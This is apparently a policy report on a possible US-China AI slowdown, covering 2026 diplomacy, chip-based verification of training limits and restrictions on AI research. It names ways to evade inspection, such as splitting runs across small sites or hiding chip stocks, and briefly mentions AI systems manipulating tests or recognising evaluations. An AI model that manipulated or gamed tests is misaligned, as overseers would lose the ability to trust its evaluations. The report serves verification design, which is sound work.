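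In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have reason to attack before that state obtained it. Its makers might also lose control of something so powerful. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

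### Which game the governments are playing

Common descriptions of the AI race do not establish whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains the dilemma by noting that everyone might be safer slowing down together, while any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. The same is true of an assurance game, where slowing down while a rival races is also the worst outcome. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a government would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

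In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) in effect treats a slowdown as an assurance game. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. She argues that neither country gains by losing control of its own systems, but that restraint is rational only if each has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. She proposes that they agree in advance to slow or pause specified kinds of development when certain warning signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate tests. Since perfect verification is impossible, she aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that neither country gains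 by it.

A government's view of how dangerous AI is can determine which game it is in. Suppose it values a disaster at −5 and would otherwise get 5 from racing alone. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, racing alone is worth 4 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5), the same as mutual restraint. At 20%, it is worth 3, as in the assurance game. The risk would also lower the payoffs for the other outcomes in which somebody races, but would not change their order. Two governments with the same interests could therefore want different things because one is more worried. If one government would race regardless, its rival, knowing this, would race too, and there would be no slowdown.

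Some governments may not want mutual restraint. A government that sees little danger and large gains in rapid progress would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down. Theorists call this deadlock. Trump's public statements fit it fairly well. He has called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The American economy also depends heavily on rapid progress. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%.

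The foreign-actor objection assumes that countries would like to slow down but cannot trust one another. In 2026 the American president objected to slowing down at all. Inspections cannot solve that kind of deadlock, because the government would not want the agreement even if everyone were certain to keep it.

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The argument about the United States seems incomplete. American law cannot slow Chinese developers, so a president who feared what they might build would have a reason to want a treaty. The argument about China depends on how much access inspectors would need.

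Chatham House thinks that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. The Hugging Face breach in July was a small test of this. Altman told reporters that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its training because of it. The breach helped change the minds of company leaders, but not Trump's.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

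Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. They discussed AI guardrails at the first meeting, in Beijing, but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The US and Chinese governments both rejected company leaders' calls in September to pace AI development. Trump dismissed the idea as a gift to China, and China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged that day that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Trump and Xi might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

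American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations. Diplomats from the two countries had previously met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In the week of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

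The leaders still sounded far apart in Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI development to remain "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits, and noted that it was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

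The summit ended on 25 September, and both governments published the results the next day. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Chinese statements, however, continued to refer to AI.

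Days later, on 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. He also said the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". Both remarks are consistent with the September agreement, since an incident channel does not restrict what a company can build.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to warrant an alert, or what should happen after one. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced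 systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had announced no date by 17 November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue, which does not show whether they had met. The countries' leaders discussed AI in November, but that was not a working session between officials.

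Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase is his description of a private conversation, so it is poor evidence of a commitment by either country. He also said that day that he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology.

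The most specific statement came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says that competition has "nothing to do with" the agreement, and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new pledge would work.

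These agreements concern communication and use, not the pace of development. Through the incident channel, a government would learn that something had gone wrong in the other country, but not how large a model its rival was training or how fast its research was moving. A rule about military decisions does not limit what either country builds. Both agreements could still make a later slowdown easier. Regular warnings between officials might raise each side's confidence in the other, which an assurance game requires. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, although he warns that distrust could obstruct even that.

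Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters lists tariffs and the trade truce as the topics for that meeting.

### What China wants

Chinese officials favour rules for AI but not a slowdown. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, and he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) gives equal weight to his remarks on development, which he said should be inclusive and promote common prosperity. After the Washington summit, Wang had said that the leaders agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress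 in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On the day Trump rejected working with Xi on governance, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported a Chinese spokesperson's offer to continue the talks.

Trump's claim that China shares his position is partly right, because China did reject the companies' call to slow down. But China also wants international rules, which Trump opposes, and has been recruiting other countries to help write them. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

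China closely links safety rules to access to chips. Xi wanted Washington to loosen its chip controls, and Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China is bound to be suspicious if the United States, which leads in AI and is already trying to hold China back, proposes that everyone slow down.

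Being behind also changes China's payoffs, which the tables treat as equal to America's. An agreement that froze both countries at their present levels would leave China in second place. If its leaders expect to catch up, mutual restraint is worth less to them than to the Americans. If they expect self-improving AI to give the United States a lead they can't close, a freeze might be the best offer they will get. Chinese officials' public statements don't show which they expect.

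In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes the "fearmongering" remark partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He expects Chinese companies to find more evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models, and thinks Beijing may then reconsider its position.

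Some senior Chinese scientists have already accepted the case for limits. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several other Chinese experts met Western colleagues in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences. They signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. American companies worry about the same kind of self-improvement. But the Chinese signatories did not speak for their government, and the rule could permit very fast progress if people approve everything.

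Other Chinese experts attach more importance to the process. After the Washington summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stable relations last. That goal is modest, but it is close to what the summit produced.

### Pressure inside the United States

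Trump's position is less popular than the lack of an agreement might suggest. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Neither figure measures support for slowing down while China continues, which is the prospect Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, raised on Fox Business when he rejected a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China". A voter could agree with Johnson and still want both countries to slow down together.

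Public concern had produced little law by the autumn. In a June executive order, Trump asked developers to submit certain frontier models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, but submission is voluntary. Bipartisan talks in the Senate stalled in September. Senator Ted Cruz, who took part, said he hoped to move forward after the November midterms.

American companies may also face a legal risk if they slow down together without the government, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. A shared schedule or a joint promise to delay products would be stronger evidence of such an agreement than several executives welcoming the same idea. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their plans vague, but outsiders could check a slowdown only if the plans were specific.

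Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. He argues that the government would need to remove such barriers, turn any industry consensus into binding rules so that no company could defect, and eventually extend those rules abroad. A congressional limit on every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. It would also give American negotiators something concrete to offer China in exchange for a matching limit.

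## Detecting forbidden training runs

The chance of catching a forbidden training run depends mostly on how many chips it uses. A run on 10,000 advanced chips needs a large building and several megawatts of electricity, and intelligence agencies could probably find it with methods they already have. A run on 100 chips fits in a room and is harder to find. Such runs matter more each year, because better training methods let 100 chips achieve more.

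### Why inspectors would count chips

Training takes data, algorithms and computer chips. A developer can copy data and algorithms in secret, but it has to buy chips from a supplier and house them somewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore based their proposals mainly on chips in *Verification for International AI Governance*, their July 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

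The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty relies on counting chips because very few companies can make them. In late 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and perhaps only two or three plants could run the process that most AI chips required. ASML of the Netherlands alone made the lithography machines those plants needed, and two or three companies dominated the market for the special memory used in AI chips.

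China's own chip industry is growing, and TSMC's order book doesn't cover the chips it makes. Counting them would require access to Chinese factories.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. One Nvidia H100, the chip that most verification proposals use as their unit, draws 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power takes substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph.

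### The thresholds, worked through

The MIRI draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. Countries would have to declare every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use FLOP as a substitute.

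These limits are low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the proposed ban's threshold. The draft would stop all frontier training except for exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A milder slowdown agreement could set a higher threshold, which would make breaches larger and easier to detect.

Suppose someone trains a model on 16 H100s, the most that could stay undeclared. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. The 16 chips would then perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

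10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about 5 years

Scher and colleagues calculate that the owner of an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and 50% efficiency. On either set of assumptions, passing the monitoring threshold would take weeks at most, while reaching the ban would take years.

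Larger clusters get there much sooner. The table uses the faster MIRI figures and the draft's timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
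| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run, which leaves little room for delay. The draft is also inconsistent about the deadlines, since its treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find every cluster.

### Registering chips and inspecting sites

The system would begin with owners declaring their clusters to their own government, which would send an international technical body a register of chip types, numbers and locations and update it every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. But a government that intended to cheat would leave its secret chips off the register, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

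Inspectors would therefore compare the register with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. Even a count that was 99% complete could miss a serious breach. Suppose suppliers had sold two million H100s into a country and inspectors could account for all but 1% of them. The missing 20,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours if one developer had them all in one place. The shortfall would still be a strong reason to start looking, and the missing chips would need a building and a power supply.

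New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Inspectors would follow them from the factory, through packaging and testing, until an operator installed them at a declared site. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Most large data centres could keep their current locations and owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would generally move into monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Operators would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

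Governments could also demand a challenge inspection of a site they suspected. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. However, each one would need unanimous approval from the draft's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, although its veto would look suspicious.

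AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that under existing treaties, countries tend not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected cheat. It proposes letting anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help against a country under American or Chinese protection, but it would work against the United States or China itself only if both had given up their vetoes in advance.

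### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector in a data centre can count chips but cannot see what they are being used for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors need a way to tell these uses apart, but the inspected country will not want them to see its models, data or code.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide the necessary evidence by itself:

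- security features inside chips that keep a record of their work
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use, backed by re-running some of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Network taps might let inspectors check secret work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable carrying information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would check the data and report only what the two countries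 had agreed to disclose.

Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a small random sample of records. Suppose the run leaves 5,000 separate records, any one of which would expose it, and inspectors examine one record in a thousand at random. The chance that they miss all 5,000 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, relies on this advantage, because a cheat has to escape detection in every check. Real records would be less conclusive. The draft also warns that a mismatch might come from a faulty machine, so the two countries would need an agreed way to investigate it before either alleged a breach.

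A cruder method is to measure only how much data moves between servers. During training, the copies of a model have to exchange corrections after each step, whereas during inference, when a finished model answers users, each copy can work alone. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the difference on two servers with two chips each. Training moved about a gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes a second that inference moved. Capping traffic at one megabyte a second left enough capacity to produce text, images and video but made training impractically slow. The method also withstood a simple attempt to evade it with a training technique that cut traffic by about 99%.

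That result is encouraging, but the test was very small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype lacks realism and that the method has major drawbacks. Even loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so inspectors would need to allow an exception for that, and better techniques for training over slow connections could defeat the method. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to detect because it uses much of its compute to generate answers, which looks like ordinary inference.

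### Satellites, electricity and people

None of these checks helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from their system. Finding them would depend mostly on remote observation and information from people.

Satellites can spot facilities with more than about 10,000 H100s by their size, substations and waste heat. Monitoring electricity use would help narrow the search. A violator might disguise a data centre as another plant that uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all aluminium smelters to check that they still produce aluminium. Satellites and power monitoring become much less useful below 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips, and neither method as useful at 100. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

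Whistleblowers can reveal much smaller projects. The MIRI draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of such programmes depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 199 authors. If a secret project employed that many people, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 86%. If careful selection of staff cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report would fall to 18%. A state project would choose its staff for loyalty, so whistleblowers are more useful for detecting breaches by companies than by governments.

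Intelligence agencies could help AI inspectors detect forbidden training runs, as they have helped nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used information from member states when it investigated Iran's undeclared enrichment, and intelligence also prompted it to demand a special inspection of North Korea's plutonium production. However, an agency may refuse to publish its evidence because that would expose its sources, and the accused country can then dismiss the charge as invented.

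### How long the technology would take

The designers disagree about how much of this could begin now. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that cheats could get round the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors until research has progressed substantially. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential tests.

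Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring mechanisms inside chips to take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two, and replacing the chips might take about four. Until the mechanisms are in place, the researchers propose giving inspectors continuous physical access and requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. An agreement could therefore start before the technology was ready, but it would leave some data centres idle.

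The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100s, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes its findings, including failures. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need such equipment on more than a thousand racks. The *System overview* draft aims for deployment within weeks or months using parts already on the market, but this is a design goal, not a test result.

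The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors. Shih, Song and colleagues discuss methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, some of which they consider much more mature than others. They think that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that experts from both countries can discuss the problem in the same terms.

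AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for new technology. Under its plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code, work logs and computing records. Companies already collect most of this information, so inspectors could start soon after governments agreed. They could also enforce rules that can't be checked by counting FLOP, such as limits on which skills a company may improve by post-training.

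The timetable therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to keep secret. Governments willing to let a rival's inspectors read their companies' messages could start almost at once, while those that insist on revealing only whether they comply would have to wait for technology that so far works only in prototypes.

Preparation could shorten the wait for a working verification system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing confidential information, and setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps later. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

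### How better algorithms wear down a fixed threshold

Even if verification worked perfectly and no training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, models could still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

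At a threefold gain each year, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today is 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

In a little over four years, training that the draft now bans would need only 10²² FLOP, the point at which monitoring begins. The limit on undeclared clusters would fail sooner, because after two and a half years a single H100 running for two years could do what takes 16 of them today. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, which even the draft does not propose.

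The threefold figure may now be too low, since it dates from before AI systems did a large share of AI research. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with what seems to be far less compute, which may be a sign of faster gains. Some of those gains may come from copying, but anyone violating an agreement could also copy.

An agreement could lower its thresholds as methods improved. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. Lower thresholds would cover smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. That creates a different detection problem, because much of this research needs little compute. Without such restrictions, a training threshold would gain a few years at most.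 That might be enough for an agreement meant to gain a year or two, but not for one meant to last decades.

### Hidden chips and scattered sites

Many chips are already missing from any reliable record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They argue that most of the world's chips are still in relatively few large facilities, and that police can find many of the others through informers, sting operations and suppliers' records. Their argument is stronger for chips held by private owners than for chips a government wants to keep hidden.

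Chips last only a few years in normal use, so a hidden stock would gradually wear out. But as long as algorithms improve threefold a year, each working chip becomes three times as useful for training. A secret stock could lose half its chips in a year and still be used to train a better model than before. Delaying an agreement therefore makes it harder to verify, because there are more chips to find and each missing one matters more.

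A developer could also spread a run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, about 1,000 chips in all, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days if they lost no efficiency by working together. They would lose some, because ordinary training moves huge amounts of data between chips, but methods that need less communication are improving. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that training across many sites will work almost as well as training in one place, and conclude that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

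The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, and would restrict research into training across scattered sites. These rules would prohibit evading the limits by splitting a training run across sites, but wouldn't help detect it. Detection would depend on evidence from the purchase of about $30 million worth of chips, the people running the sites, and data traffic between the sites.

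This weakness is more serious if inspectors need to catch small breaches. Baker and colleagues limit their design to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP at the MIRI rate, ten times the draft's limit. Their system could thus work as designed and still miss a run that the MIRI draft forbids. An agreement that aimed only to slow the largest developers could probably tolerate such a miss, but the MIRI draft could not, because it is based on the view that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

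### Military sites and spying

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI and will not want foreigners in their data centres. For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Harack and colleagues assume that even very secret uses might need verification, so they designed their methods to reveal as little as possible. Both approaches help only if the government admits that the site exists. An undeclared data centre on a military base would be hard for outsiders to enter or observe, though a large one would still need a lot of power.

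AI Frontiers points out that Russian and American inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades to count warheads. This shows that rivals can accept such visits, but warheads are much easier to check than training runs. Inspectors can verify most of what a treaty limiting warhead numbers requires by counting them, but counting chips doesn't show what they have been computing.

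Inspection could also enable spying, because an inspector who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model may learn how it trains permitted ones. Harack argues in Lawfare that cryptography could largely remove this problem by letting one country run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. Large-scale systems for this still need development, and each country would have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the equipment.

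AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would add little risk of leaks, because rival states can already get AI companies' secrets through hackers and disloyal staff. But stealing selected files is harder and less reliable than having permission to read all of them every day. The United States would also have more to lose, since its companies are ahead. If Chinese developers learned from inspections how American models work, China could catch up faster while both countries kept the agreement, and would be in a stronger position if it later left.

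## Detecting forbidden research

A better way of training AI may be only a few lines of code, which one person can memorise and carry across a border. Finding it may take only a handful of chips. The objection about foreign actors is therefore more persuasive for research than for large training runs, which need buildings and electricity. An agreement that limited only training could avoid this problem, but might not work for long.

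### Why some proposals restrict research

If training became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given model would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, which would undermine the MIRI draft's training limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from 3 to 60 times. At 60 times, the same fall would take less than 14 months. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

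Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, also worry about sudden breakthroughs and about new kinds of AI that need few chips. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, gives another reason for limiting research on algorithms, which is that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. That plan would therefore let compute grow while heavily limiting progress in algorithms.

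The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, chip manufacturing and AI chip design. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. The draft would ban the rest, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

IFP proposes a milder approach, in which governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. This would require much less policing of individual scientists but leave more ways for capabilities to grow.

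### Where the line would fall

The MIRI draft covers only methods that significantly raise capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. A paper on a training method that saved 1% of compute would presumably be legal, yet about 110 such savings would triple efficiency if they compounded fully.

The draft restricts more efficient AI chips partly because a data centre that used them would draw less power and be easier to hide. Graphics chips for games do much of the same arithmetic, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits. However, a games company might have good reasons to add both to its chips.

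Safety research can also raise capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped it would help make AI safer, and it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. The draft's test for research is its effect on general capability, so it could restrict a similar study today, even though the halt is meant to give safety researchers more time. Allowing such work under monitoring would be a sensible compromise, but officials would have to guess its effects in advance.

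A mathematician working alone is the hardest researcher to detect. She has no colleagues to report her, may need no chips, and may not know that her theorem has a use in AI. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, another version of the treaty text, restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. That might formally cover her work, but inspectors could not find her until she published or told someone. An agreement could at most stop others from developing her idea.

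### Whom inspectors would watch, and how

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or others with few resources. He expects the last group to progress slowly unless they find a new paradigm.

The number of people to watch depends on how widely inspectors look. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could plausibly interview the companies' technical staff regularly, but not millions of people.

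Scher sorts 28 measures into four groups and informally ranks the measures within each group, weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research still needed. The table keeps his order.

| Target | Measure | Cost, intrusion or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblower programmes | Easy to start and minimally invasive |
| | Spying on known high-risk people and organisations | Uses existing methods, but invades privacy |
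| | Intelligence searches for unknown projects | Harder than finding weapons programmes, because research needs few chips |
| | Interviews with researchers and officials | Easy to start; the home country might supervise |
| | International search warrants | Very intrusive; might need an international judge |
| | Leaders' public condemnation of secret projects | Cheap, but proves nothing |
| | Lie detectors | Unreliable; at best a reason to investigate further |
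| | Sting operations | Investigators must deceive their targets |
| Declared organisations | AI review of code | Can keep secrets from human inspectors, but someone might fool the AI |
| | Resident auditors | Outsiders work on site full-time |
| | Monitoring software on work devices | Very intrusive, though automation could limit what inspectors see |
| | Checks on the use of chip design software | Needs the help of a few software companies |
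| | Checks at chip factories | Needs the help of a few manufacturers |
| | Signed statements from several employees | Cheap, but ineffective against a skilled cheat |
| | Registration of research plans | Mostly prevents accidents; results are hard to predict |
| | Review before publication | Ends some open scientific work |
| | Teaching researchers the rules | Cheap, but only supports other measures |
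| | Records available on request | Less intrusive than auditors, but weaker evidence |
| | Tests for unexplained gains in AI models | Miss secret models, and models may recognise tests |
| | Secure workplaces without personal devices | Very intrusive |
| Declared chips | Review of training runs for new methods | Inspectors or their software must read the code |
| | Monitoring the text that goes into and out of AI models | Reaches users' work, and users may disguise research |
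| | Review of training data | Needs further technical research |
| | Monitoring chips for signs of experiments | Permitted work may look similar |
| | Allowing only approved models | Hard to prove which model is running |
| Spread of abilities | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Might require limits on code in training data |
| | Preventing the spread of such AI | Company security would probably not stop a powerful state |
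| | Keeping algorithms and data secret | Buys time, but small secrets leak easily |

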